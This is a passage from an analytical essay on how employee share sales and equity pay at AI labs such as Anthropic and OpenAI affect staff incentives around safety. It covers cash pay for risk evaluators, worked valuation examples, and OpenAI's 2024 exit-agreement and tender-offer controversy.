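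Staff who refuse to sell their shares because they expect the price to jump further have at least as much reason to favour rapid growth as those who sell. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's shares implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion in trading among private investors, but almost nobody was willing to sell.

An employee who has to wait for a listing cares about the share price in several years' time, but one with a tender offer coming up cares about this year's price too. Suppose a lab can raise the price at the next sale by 10% by cutting short its safety testing, and an employee owns $10 million of shares. The table shows how much she gains or loses if she must hold them all, and if she sells 40% at the next sale.

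| Effect of the shortcut on the later price | She holds everything | She sells 40% at the next sale |
|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | Loses $2 million | Loses $0.8 million |
| 5% lower | Loses $0.5 million | Gains $0.1 million |
| 10% higher | Gains $1 million | Gains $1 million |

If the shortcut eventually seriously damages the company, she has a financial reason to oppose it whether or not she can sell, though a weaker one if she can. If the public bears all the harm and the company prospers, she gains from the shortcut whether she sells or holds, so forcing her to hold her shares achieves nothing. Being able to sell reverses her interest only when the later fall is fairly small compared with the immediate rise. The more she can sell at once, the larger the later fall can be before she loses money from the shortcut. At 20%, the cap in Anthropic's first buyback, she would profit only if the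 later fall was less than 2.5%.

So early selling worsens incentives in fewer cases than one might first think. Those cases could still matter, because a lab might well gain a lot from an early launch and lose only modestly from its consequences years later.

A better reply to the comparison between selling and holding is that share sales may affect how labs pay people. Staff value shares less when they can't sell them. The Business Times described employee share sales as important in a competitive market for AI staff, especially as large start-ups stay private for longer. Without these sales, a lab might have to offer more salary and less equity to attract the same people. If so, the sales reduce current shareholding employees' exposure to the lab's growth but allow the lab to give out more shares later. Bebchuk and Fried described a similar cycle among executives, whose companies give them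 new equity to restore the incentive they lost by selling.

The prospect of selling may also change who joins. Broughman and Wansley expect early sales to attract founders with a wider range of attitudes to risk. By the same reasoning, a lab that offers regular sales could recruit more cautious people, who wouldn't have joined for shares they couldn't sell. They might worry more than their colleagues about what the lab was building, even if they owned as many shares.

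## The case that share sales change little

People can conclude for opposite reasons that tender offers hardly matter for safety. Some think that owning shares barely affects what staff say or do, so selling them does neither good nor harm. Others think that shares affect staff so strongly that selling a fifth of them, or even half, leaves the problem in place. Both views can't be right about the same person, but the first could be right about an engineer with no say over releases and the second about an evaluator whose test results can delay a launch.

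### Whether equity sways staff at all

The most direct testimony that equity has little effect comes from an Anthropic employee who commented online on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith's announcement of his move. The employee owned equity and hadn't yet had a chance to sell any. If equity doesn't sway someone who still holds all of it, selling shares can't reduce its influence on that person.

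The employee admitted to being biased in many ways, but thought that worry about the shares made up a "tiny tiny fraction" of that bias. Friends and colleagues, a stable high-status job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the attraction of being in the know all seemed to be much stronger influences. The employee couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares while arguing inside Anthropic for steps that would cost it money. The employee also expected colleagues to donate to similar causes, and so had almost the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed with or without a personal stake.

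Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders should take this possibility seriously, but added that someone really driven by equity would put much more effort into saving tax. That is better evidence because it concerns behaviour, but it isn't strong, since plenty of people neglect their tax planning and would still hate to lose a million dollars.

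Another participant accepted that having all your friends and colleagues believe in something may distort your judgement more than equity does, but thought staff should still refuse the equity and plan for the social pressure. This seems right to me, because a larger bias is no reason to keep a smaller one unless the smaller one is hard to remove. But the social pressure does limit what a share sale can achieve, since an employee who sells everything still has the same friends, job and office.

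The lab itself would also still need revenue, even if its staff sold shares. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race to build advanced AI, and wished he were more confident that it would do so despite "all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary".

Some employees who sell shares may also end up with no more cash to live on than before, because they spend the proceeds on exercising more of their stock options. A participant who had helped colleagues at Anthropic plan their taxes and donations believed that many people eligible for earlier sales had done this.

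### What one employee can do to the share price

One person's work hardly moves the share price, which gives economists a separate reason to doubt that equity steers ordinary staff. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2004; journal version 2005), Oyer and Schaefer tested whether companies could sensibly be using options to make middle managers work harder.

Oyer and Schaefer used a survey from 2000 of companies that gave options to most of their staff. From the size of each company's grants, they calculated how much extra value each manager would have to produce for the grants to make sense. Managers value such risky pay at less than it costs the company, so any extra effort it encourages has to make up at least the difference.

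The largest company in the study gave a typical middle manager options worth $272,000, about three years' salary. The company was worth more than $50 billion, so she received only about 0.0001% of any increase in its value, or roughly a dollar for each million she added. Options would be the best way to motivate her only if they led her to produce an extra $63,500 a year and two cents were enough to compensate her for the extra effort. If she had a more typical aversion to risk, the figures would be $1.5 million a year and 50 cents. If she minded such valuable effort so little, the company could surely find a cheaper way to get it.

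The engineer in the opening example had a larger stake in her company than this manager did, but it was still tiny. Counting unvested units, she held about 0.016% of OpenAI before her sale and just under 0.01% after it. If her work added $1 million to the company's value, her stake would have risen by about $160 before the sale and $97 after it. That $63 difference seems unlikely to change how she works.

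Oyer and Schaefer found that two other explanations fit the data better. One is that equity attracts optimists. At 205 of the 216 companies, a manager who was mildly averse to risk and expected the shares to rise by 25% a year would have preferred her actual package to a cash package that cost the company the same. The other is that unvested equity keeps people from leaving. When an industry booms, rival companies offer higher wages, but the unvested options also become more valuable, so the employer doesn't have to renegotiate everyone's salary.

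If labs grant equity to attract people who believe in their prospects and to retain them, a tender offer leaves both effects mostly intact. An employee who joined because she believed in the lab's prospects still believes in them after selling some shares, and she would still lose her unvested shares if she left.

This research is limited evidence about safety. Oyer and Schaefer studied how hard middle managers work, so their figures don't include any pressure from colleagues who fear for the share price. Staff at AI labs also have far more money at stake than most of those managers did.

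The two economists allowed one exception. Equity can work as an incentive if employees can take actions that greatly affect the company's value, require almost no effort and are extremely hard for the company to observe. Few middle managers are in that position, but a safety evaluator may be. Interpreting an ambiguous test result leniently takes her no effort, might save a launch worth billions of dollars and might never be detected.

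### Why selling part of a stake may not be enough

Adam Scholl's proposal in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* concerns people in this position. He observed that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for warning about risks could lose a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and thought companies could avoid it simply by paying risk evaluators in cash.

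He didn't discuss tender offers in the proposal, but they wouldn't satisfy him, because employees could still lose a lot of money after selling. Suppose the engineer in the opening example is an evaluator, and that a damning report from her would lower OpenAI's share price by 10%. Before the 2024 sale, the report would cost her about $2.5 million. After she sold $10 million of shares, it would still cost her $1.5 million. Even if there were no sale cap and she sold every vested share, her unvested units would lose about $1.3 million in value. Her next grant would increase the amount she could lose.

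The earlier argument for share sales applies to an evaluator who knows the model is dangerous but is afraid to say so, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose $1.5 million. Scholl had a different worry. When a participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move questioned whether a man whom equity could sway was right for the job, Scholl replied that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious when survival is at stake. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are unclear. Savings don't help an evaluator who has talked herself into a favourable reading of the evidence, because she sees no danger to report.

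Scholl, the reader who had asked Carlsmith why he was taking equity, thought that anyone helping to design Claude's character should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe. Ideally, he thought, people with influence over risk assessments would also sell their shares in other AI companies. He considered shares in their own employer the more serious problem, because staff have much more influence over their own company's value.

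Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He thought it also applied to staff outside safety roles, and most of all to the leadership, who have unusually large amounts of both equity and influence. Refusing the equity would remove much of the conflict, although people can also keep quiet to protect a salary. He still planned to accept the equity for now. He noted that he would have a conflict even before any of his shares vested, since he would receive them if he stayed long enough.

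### Whether a warning is worth more from someone with money at stake

Evaluators may have more influence over their colleagues if they keep a stake in the lab. A commenter who had suggested a similar cash-pay policy to various people called this the best objection they had heard. If an evaluator owns as many shares as her colleagues and still recommends stopping a launch, they can see that she is giving up money to do so. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is convincing because an insincere person wouldn't bear the cost. Her colleagues may also feel more loyalty to someone paid as they are, and so be more willing to accept a decision that costs them money.

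Some invented numbers illustrate what the company gains and loses. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 20% of the safe ones, since false alarms do her little harm. An evaluator paid in equity flags only 60% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones.

| Evaluator's pay | Chance that the model is dangerous if she warns | Chance that it is dangerous if she doesn't | Dangerous models she lets through |
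|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 33% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Equity | 77% | 4.3% | 40% |

The equity-paid evaluator's warnings are more than twice as likely to be right as the cash-paid evaluator's, but she lets through four times as many dangerous models, and a model she doesn't flag is more likely to be dangerous. The better arrangement depends on how the company responds to warnings. If it investigates every one, it should prefer the cash-paid evaluator, because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. If it ignores any warning that is less than 50% likely to be right, it will ignore all of the cash-paid evaluator's warnings.

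The commenter thought a key question was how often evaluators fail to raise the alarm and how often everyone else fails to heed it. The commenter presented the objection without endorsing it, and still concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

Another participant thought the idea was backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take actions it has ideally set out in advance. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much she sacrificed, the company's risk management system is broken. The first commenter agreed with the ideal but didn't expect labs to live up to it, and thought deciding the right actions in advance was somewhat tricky.

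Later events partly support that pessimism. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the company's rules for releasing models, Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first. When a lab has fewer fixed rules, its evaluators have to rely more on persuasion, so it matters more whether their colleagues believe them.

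Owning shares probably makes an employee's warning less credible to people outside the company. A participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move noted that many people think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. An outsider who believes this will see an employee's shares as a motive for her warning, however much she expects to lose. But the same participant could imagine an employee being more persuasive among colleagues by saying that a decision would hurt everyone's equity, including their own.

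Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits this distinction. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before any of his equity there vested. He had both made a sacrifice and removed his conflict of interest. His position is much clearer than that of an employee who has sold part of her stake. She still has a conflict of interest, and colleagues who know she has already made millions from her shares may find her remaining sacrifice less impressive.

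### What paying evaluators in cash would involve

One objection to Scholl's proposal was its cost. A commenter estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 such people would cost an extra $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations, and that OpenAI could probably raise the full $600 million anyway.

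The cost of replacing evaluators' equity looks less important now. At OpenAI's reported average of $1.5 million in stock pay, doing so for 100 evaluators would cost $150 million. The company spent nearly 50 times that on its August 2026 buyback.

Keeping evaluators' pay competitive is harder. Suppose Anthropic had given an evaluator $500,000 in cash in May 2025 and another employee $500,000 in shares. By early December 2026, the shares would have been worth nearly $11 million. Although the two packages were worth the same when granted, few people would feel that the lab had treated the evaluator equally, and some evaluators would move to another team as soon as they could.

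Carlsmith also worried that expecting safety staff to give up their equity would be a very large pay cut, unlike paying them in cash at the same overall level as their colleagues. Lower pay would make safety work less attractive to strong researchers who care about both safety and money, and he thought there might be many of them.

A lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Testers and safety researchers are obvious candidates, but executives decide what to do with the results. If a lab replaced shares with cash only for its testers, the people with the most shares and the most power would still have a conflict of interest. One commenter would have felt much better if no technical or policy staff held ordinary equity, but feared that this might be too expensive.

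The same commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely and massively improved the world. An evaluator who held it could delay her own lab's launch without losing anything, provided someone eventually built safe AI. Ordinary shares are also worthless after a catastrophe, so windfall equity would differ from them mainly when the lab grows rich while harming other people. But somebody would have to judge whether AI had gone well, perhaps decades later, and the evaluator would have nothing to sell until then.

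Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. One reply was that this would exclude competent people without other income, and that evaluators who were short of cash would be easier to influence. Windfall equity would create the same problem if it replaced too much of their salary.

No lab appears to pay its safety evaluators only in cash. A commenter on Scholl's proposal noted that even leaders and safety staff received equity, and that job listings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind seemed to confirm this. Anthropic offered Carlsmith equity in 2025. An evaluator who wants no stake in her lab's growth therefore has to refuse part of her pay, or sell what she can and wait for the rest to vest.

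## How much of their stake staff actually sell

Whether early sales really spread staff's wealth depends on the fraction they sell and on how fast the price rises afterwards.

### An Anthropic employee who sold the maximum

Anthropic's May 2025 buyback let employees sell up to 20% of their vested shares, with a limit of $2 million each. An employee with $10 million of vested shares could therefore sell $2 million. If she sold the full amount, 80% of her wealth would still be in Anthropic, ignoring tax and any other savings. A colleague with $50 million of vested shares could sell only 4% of them.

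Anthropic was then valued at $61.5 billion. If her remaining shares had grown in line with its headline valuation, they would have been worth about $45 million in early 2026, when the company was valued at $350 billion, and would have made up 96% of her wealth. At $1.5 trillion, roughly the listing valuation given in Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they would have been worth about $195 million, or 99% of her wealth.

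These sums overstate her gain because Anthropic kept issuing shares to investors and staff, which made its valuation rise faster than its share price. Dividing the valuations by the share prices gives about 11 billion shares in March 2025 and 18 billion at the listing, counting options and units as shares. She had the same 1.43 million shares throughout. The table values them at the split-adjusted prices from Protos, the $83 that investors paid in the listing, and the price in early December.

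| Date | Share price | Her remaining shares | Part of her wealth in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, after the buyback | $5.61 | $8.0 million | 80% |
| September 2025 funding round | $14.10 | $20.1 million | 91% |
| April 2026 tender offer | $25.91 | $36.9 million | 95% |
| May 2026 funding round | $58.90 | $84.0 million | 98% |
| November 2026 listing | $83 | $118.4 million | 98% |
| 3 December 2026 | about $121 | $172.5 million | 99% |

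The headline method overstates the value of her shares at the listing by about two-thirds. The percentages hardly change, though, because $2 million is small compared with either value. The price had to rise only 25% for her remaining shares to be worth $10 million again, and it rose 151% within four months.

After the listing, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*, and stood near $121 eight days later. Her shares gained about $67 million in that time, more than thirty times the value of what she had sold in the buyback.

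A second sale would have diversified her wealth more than the first. Suppose the terms allowed her to sell another 20% of her shares in April 2026. She would have received $7.4 million, and at the listing price 91% of her wealth would have been in Anthropic instead of 98%.

### An OpenAI employee who sold the maximum

An OpenAI employee with $100 million of shares in October 2025 could sell $30 million and keep $70 million. The sale valued the company at $500 billion, and the March 2026 funding round valued it at $730 billion pre-money. Her remaining shares would then have been worth about $102 million, or 77% of her wealth.

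This sum again uses valuations, so it overstates her gain if OpenAI issued shares to staff in those five months.

The two employees' results differ mainly because Anthropic's share price rose much faster. If *f* is the fraction an employee sells and *g* is the number of times the price then multiplies, the part of her wealth in the lab is:

(1 − *f*) × *g* / [(1 − *f*) × *g* + *f*]

For the Anthropic employee, *f* is 0.2 and *g* at the listing is 14.8. For the OpenAI employee, *f* is 0.3 and *g* is 1.46. If the Anthropic employee had been able to sell 30%, she would still have had 97% of her wealth in Anthropic. If the OpenAI employee had sold only 20%, she would have had 85% of her wealth in OpenAI.

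The Anthropic figures also cover a longer period, eighteen months compared with five for OpenAI. But after four months, at Anthropic's price then, its employee already had 91%, so the extra time isn't the main reason.

Repeated sales can diversify an employee's wealth quite well when the share price is steady. OpenAI's August 2026 buyback used the same valuation as the March round. If she had been able to sell another $30 million in that buyback, only 55% of her wealth would have remained in OpenAI.

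How much staff can sell also depends on whether the cap is a dollar amount or a percentage. OpenAI's reported limit in October 2025 was a dollar amount, so an employee with $20 million of eligible shares could sell them all and keep only her newer shares and unvested units. Anthropic's 20% limit in 2025 kept even employees with small holdings heavily invested. OpenAI's terms therefore let ordinary staff diversify much more than the example of a person with $100 million suggests.

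### Anthropic staff who chose to hold

Investors had lined up $5–6 billion for Anthropic's 2026 employee share sale, and The Business Times noted beforehand that the final amount would depend on how many eligible employees chose to sell. Investors bought 179.9 million shares for about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which drew on the prospectus. Between 7% and 22% of the money went unspent, most likely because eligible staff preferred to keep their shares.

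The shortfall was modest, as buyers still spent most of the money on offer. It suggests that some Anthropic staff chose to keep shares they could have sold, so a larger sale would have done little to diversify their holdings. At OpenAI, by contrast, about 75 people sold as much as the cap allowed in October 2025, and at least some of them would probably have sold more.

The total doesn't show who kept their shares. Rich early employees may have kept everything while junior colleagues sold what they could, or the other way round. A strict cap on sales could also have left money unspent even if staff were eager to sell, but the reported terms don't include one. The sellers included the two Amodeis and, according to Protos, Holden Karnofsky, so not all of them were ordinary staff.

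Holding shares also doesn't reveal much about an employee's attitude to safety. An employee who thought the lab was moving too fast may still have held her shares because she expected the price to rise, as it soon did in the next funding round, or because she wanted to delay the tax or give the shares to charity.

### What staff still owned at the listing

The April sale covered only a small part of Anthropic staff's holdings. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares, or 315 million shares in total, on the first trading day. That implies a total of about 3.15 billion shares, probably including those that staff could still get by exercising options. Even if every seller in April had been a non-founder employee, they would have sold only about 5% of that total.

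Much of this wealth is in stock options. IBTimes UK put the unrealised gain on outstanding options at $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, including $50.1 billion on options that holders could already exercise. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* put the gain at $119 billion by 30 September, with about $73 billion on exercisable options. The sellers in April had received about 4% of that $119 billion.

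These gains are the difference between a share's estimated value before the listing and the average $2.91 that holders must pay for it. At $83 a share, the gain would be about $142 billion. Staff also had 1.03 billion restricted stock units. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) puts the gross value of the options and units together at $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. The units were worth about $85 billion at the listing price, but none had met their service condition by the day of the listing, so staff could not have sold them in any earlier tender offer.

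The $44 million average is a poor guide to the typical employee. Options granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, so junior staff who joined early can be richer than senior staff who joined in 2026. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each, up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and about 5,100 held more than $1 million. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) relayed these estimates from CNN. The research firm Sacra put the number with at least $1 million much lower, at about 2,800 current and former staff, but it counted only vested equity. VCCircle noted that Reuters could not verify either firm's estimates.

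Most of Anthropic's staff at the listing had been unable to take part in either of its two share sales, so those sales could not have diversified their holdings. Headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, from about 2,000. More than 60% of the workforce had therefore joined too late to have the twelve months' service reportedly required for the April sale.

### New grants, tax and gifts

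Labs also keep giving staff new equity, so staff as a group soon get back much of the exposure they sell. Anthropic's board approved 91 million units after 30 June 2026. That was about half the number of shares sold in April, but at $83 each the units were worth $7.6 billion, more than the whole April sale raised. At OpenAI, average stock pay of $1.5 million for about 4,000 employees comes to $6 billion, close to the $7 billion that staff received in the August buyback.

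But the people who receive new shares may not be the people who sold. The Anthropic employee in the first example sold about 356,000 shares in May 2025. If the 91 million new units were divided equally among all 5,300 staff, she would receive about 17,000, only a twentieth of what she sold. New grants therefore replace little of what early employees sell at a lab whose share price has soared. They matter more for recent hires, and for OpenAI staff who receive a large grant every year while the price rises slowly.

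Tax reduces an employee's savings but barely changes how concentrated her wealth is. At the 40% rate assumed earlier, the Anthropic employee keeps $1.2 million of her $2 million, but she will also owe tax on her other shares when she sells them. If the proceeds and the other shares are both valued after tax at the same rate, the percentages in the table stay the same.

Staff also have a tax reason to donate shares instead of selling them. They can put shares that have risen steeply into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they later direct money to charities. Mint's *New AI millionaires want wealth advisers* explained that donors avoid the capital-gains tax on a sale and get an immediate tax deduction. Advisers said some prospective clients wanted to give away at least a quarter of their wealth.

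Protos reported that Anthropic used about 28 million of its own shares to match those that employees donated in August 2026. The company matches donations one for one for staff with offer letters from May 2024 or later. If it matched everyone at that rate, employees gave away about 28 million shares, less than a sixth of the number sold in April.

Donating shares lowers an employee's exposure but gives her no money to live on if she loses her job. It may make her more impartial about the lab's growth, but she may still care about the share price until the fund that received the shares sells them, because a higher price means more money for the causes she supports.

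### Money that goes back into AI

An employee can sell her lab's shares and still depend on the AI industry. Newmoney's *AI*, a Greek summary of Business Insider's interviews with wealth advisers, described clients who had their salary, equity and much of their other investments tied to the same sector. At one firm, whose clients include employees of Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, about half the clients were considering reducing their technology holdings, and the rest were willing to buy more if prices fell.

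In The Daily Upside's *AI Trade’s Breadth Buoys Strategies That ‘Calibrate’ Exposure*, one investment manager said that many wealthy clients outside the labs also wanted a different kind of exposure to AI, for example through private companies that Anthropic or OpenAI might buy. If lab employees invest their proceeds this way, they will depend less on one employer but still depend on the AI boom.

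Suppose the OpenAI employee puts half of her $30 million into other AI companies. At the March 2026 valuation, 77% of her wealth is in OpenAI and 89% is in AI companies, including OpenAI. Her shares in the other companies protect her if OpenAI alone loses value, and might even rise if its customers move to rivals. But they protect her much less if a serious accident or a strict new law lowers the value of the whole industry. So they could make it easier for her to criticise OpenAI but do little to make her support a general slowdown.

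Other investments do spread the risk more widely. Newmoney's *Αυτές είναι οι κινήσεις «εξόδου» από τη φούσκα της ΑΙ* mentioned property and municipal bonds, as well as scheduled share sales. Property may still depend partly on AI, because a San Francisco house could lose value if the labs cut jobs. These reports come from advisers, who mostly see people already interested in managing their wealth, and the reports don't measure how much tender-offer money goes back into AI.

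Falling prices may change these habits. An executive at Citizens Private Bank told the Wall Street Journal that market turbulence had made start-up employees more open to diversifying (Hindustan Times, *Wealth Managers Are Racing to Cash In*, December 2026). If so, staff may be most eager to sell after the price has dropped, when investors are less willing to buy.

### Lower exposure and higher savings

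The percentage of an employee's wealth in the lab is a poor measure of how much a sale reduced her exposure. The Anthropic employee had 98% of her wealth in the company at the listing, compared with 100% if she had never sold. But her shares were worth $118 million, a fifth less than the $148 million she would have held without the sale, and the rise in price didn't undo that reduction.

But her stake was still worth more than before the buyback, because the rise in price added more value than the sale removed. The table below gives both comparisons, valuing the Anthropic employee's shares at the listing price and the OpenAI employee's at the March 2026 valuation. Savings are after 40% tax.

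| | Anthropic employee | OpenAI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure compared with never selling | 20% lower | 30% lower |
| Loss from a 10% price fall, before the sale | $1 million | $10 million |
| Loss from a 10% price fall, at the later price | $11.8 million | $10.2 million |
| Savings from the sale | $1.2 million | $18 million |
| Years those savings last at $150,000 a year | 8 | 120 |

If exposure drives behaviour, the Anthropic employee has a far stronger reason to favour her lab's growth than she had in May 2025, and the OpenAI employee has about the same reason as before. Without the sales, both would have a stronger reason than they do now.

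Later moves in the share price don't affect the Anthropic employee's $1.2 million in savings, as long as she keeps it in cash or safe bonds. The Wells Fargo team quoted by Hindustan Times recommends a similar "safety bucket" so that clients can live through large swings in their company's shares. The $1.2 million wouldn't cover the full price of a typical San Francisco home, which was $1.7 million in October 2026, according to 24 Chasa.

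The logarithmic measure used earlier for the cost of dissent reflects both changes. If she began with $200,000 in other savings, losing all her shares would have scored 3.9 on that measure before the buyback and would score 4.4 at the listing price. Without the buyback, it would have scored 6.6.

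## Who decides whether staff may sell

A private lab decides who may sell shares, when and how much, so it can put pressure on an employee even through vested shares that it has no right to take back. The pressure comes from unequal treatment: if the lab can stop some employees from selling, or limit them to selling less than others, everyone has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A lab that lets nobody sell for five years leaves all its staff short of cash, but a critic is no worse off than her colleagues.

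In at least two tender offers before mid-2024, OpenAI let current staff sell up to $10 million each and former staff only $2 million, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*. Suppose an employee owns $30 million of vested shares, the lab holds one tender offer a year starting now, the share price stays the same, and money loses a tenth of its value to her for each year she waits. The table shows what her shares are worth to her today, depending on how the lab treats her and when a listing will let her sell the rest.

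| How the lab treats her | Listing in three years | Listing in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee, sells up to $10 million a year | $27.1 million | $27.1 million |
| Former employee, sells up to $2 million a year | $22.9 million | $16.5 million |
| Excluded from every tender offer | $21.9 million | $10.5 million |

Exclusion from share sales costs a former employee $5.2 million, compared with a current employee who owns the same shares, if a listing is three years away, and $16.6 million if it is ten years away. These figures leave out the risk that the lab fails before it lists, which would make waiting worse. OpenAI's permission to sell was very valuable in the spring of 2024, when the company had no listing in prospect. It is worth less now that the company plans to list in the first half of 2027, though another long postponement would raise its value again.

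### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising the company for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a passage by Vox reporter Kelsey Piper quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

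OpenAI told departing staff in a separation letter that they had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units, as the company called its equity. Hasnain quoted the letter from Vox's follow-up report. A release of claims ordinarily means giving up the right to sue, but OpenAI's version also contained the promise not to criticise. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after only seven days.

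CNBC found that OpenAI also warned departing employees that they couldn't take part in future tender offers if they didn't sign. This threat was more believable than the threat to cancel shares they already owned, because OpenAI could carry it out by not inviting them. An employee with a good lawyer might have doubted that the company could legally cancel her shares.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", Business Insider reported. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it, according to The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions*.

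Four days later Vox published internal documents that cast doubt on Altman's account. Gizmodo noted that he and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company power over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, though he had signed the separation letter himself. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the provision, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. But whether or not he knew, an employee deciding whether to speak out had to consider what OpenAI could do to her equity.

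Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. CNBC reported that it would also stop enforcing the promises not to criticise and drop them from its standard exit papers. Agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other were an exception, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

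OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units, although Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign the exit agreement, believed he had given up his. A threat to cancel units can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Staff also had trouble finding out whether OpenAI would follow through, because departing employees who signed had promised not to mention the agreement.

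### The rules for former staff

Even after OpenAI promised not to cancel vested shares, staff still needed its permission to sell them. In late May a former employee wrote to ask whether the company would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell their units, and under what circumstances. He had received no answer when CNBC reported on the tender rules on 11 June.

OpenAI had by then held three tender offers, the first in mid-2021, and had divided sellers into three groups. Current staff sold first and had a higher cap than former staff, who typically sold months later. Former staff who had joined competitors couldn't take part in the tender offers and could sell only privately, to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. To take part in any sale, former staff also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

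OpenAI gave CNBC and its own staff practical reasons for this arrangement. Selling separately kept former employees from delaying the sale for current ones, and let OpenAI find out how much current staff wanted to sell before committing to terms for everyone else. OpenAI separated people at competitors to keep confidential information from them. The law required it to give certain information to every seller in the same tender offer, and in earlier sales this had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft.

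These are plausible reasons for holding separate sales, but they don't explain the requirement to sign exit papers or why former staff should have a cap only a fifth as high.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". If so, OpenAI hadn't enforced its exit papers, in which it had told anyone who refused to sign that they would not be eligible to sell. But the statement covered only "eligible" people, so it may have left out those who refused.

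Staff also worried about a clause that let OpenAI buy out a former employee's equity at any time, at its sole discretion, for its "fair market value". A private company's equity has no market price, so somebody has to estimate its value. When staff received their equity, they had told the US tax authority that its fair market value was $0. Some asked whether OpenAI could take it for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

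Even at a fair price, a forced sale would have cost the seller large gains. OpenAI's valuation roughly doubled in the year to December 2024, so someone the company bought out at the start of that year would have received about half of what her shares were worth at the end. But she would have had cash, which she could have used to pay a lawyer if she criticized the company. A forced purchase at a fair price is therefore a weaker threat than indefinite exclusion, at least for someone who needs money more than further gains.

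Lawyers distinguished between controlling when staff can sell shares and threatening to take shares away. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI was playing hardball, but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, had called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

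OpenAI changed the tender rules within two weeks of CNBC's report. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described a new internal document in which the company promised current and former staff the same sale cap. Former staff working at competitors could now take part on the same terms as other former staff, and OpenAI promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value. Current staff kept one advantage, because the company would cut back former staff's sales first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors would buy.

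OpenAI may still have treated current and former employees differently in at least one other way. It had sometimes let current employees donate vested shares to charity, which has tax benefits, and it didn't say whether former employees could now do the same. CNBC also did not report any change to the condition that former employees comply with company policies as OpenAI interpreted them. The former employee who had asked when the company might exclude people from sales still had no complete answer.

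### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Former staff have been able to take part in each of OpenAI's large sales since then. In December 2024 they had the same cap as current staff and were guaranteed the chance to sell at least $2 million in shares, which had previously been their maximum. Current staff had priority, but this probably made no difference because SoftBank had offered to buy slightly more than people sold.

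People at competitors also seem to have benefited. Goldman noted that three Anthropic founders who had left OpenAI, Jack Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei, appeared eligible for that sale. Under the earlier rules, they would have had to sell privately.

In October 2025 the buyers wanted more stock than the original cap allowed staff to sell, so OpenAI again had little reason to restrict former staff. Current and former employees also both took part in the August 2026 buyback, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. But OpenAI was the only buyer in that sale, which gave it new control over how much stock was bought. If it had chosen to buy too little for everyone who wanted to sell, its rule would have put current staff first. There is no sign that it bought too little.

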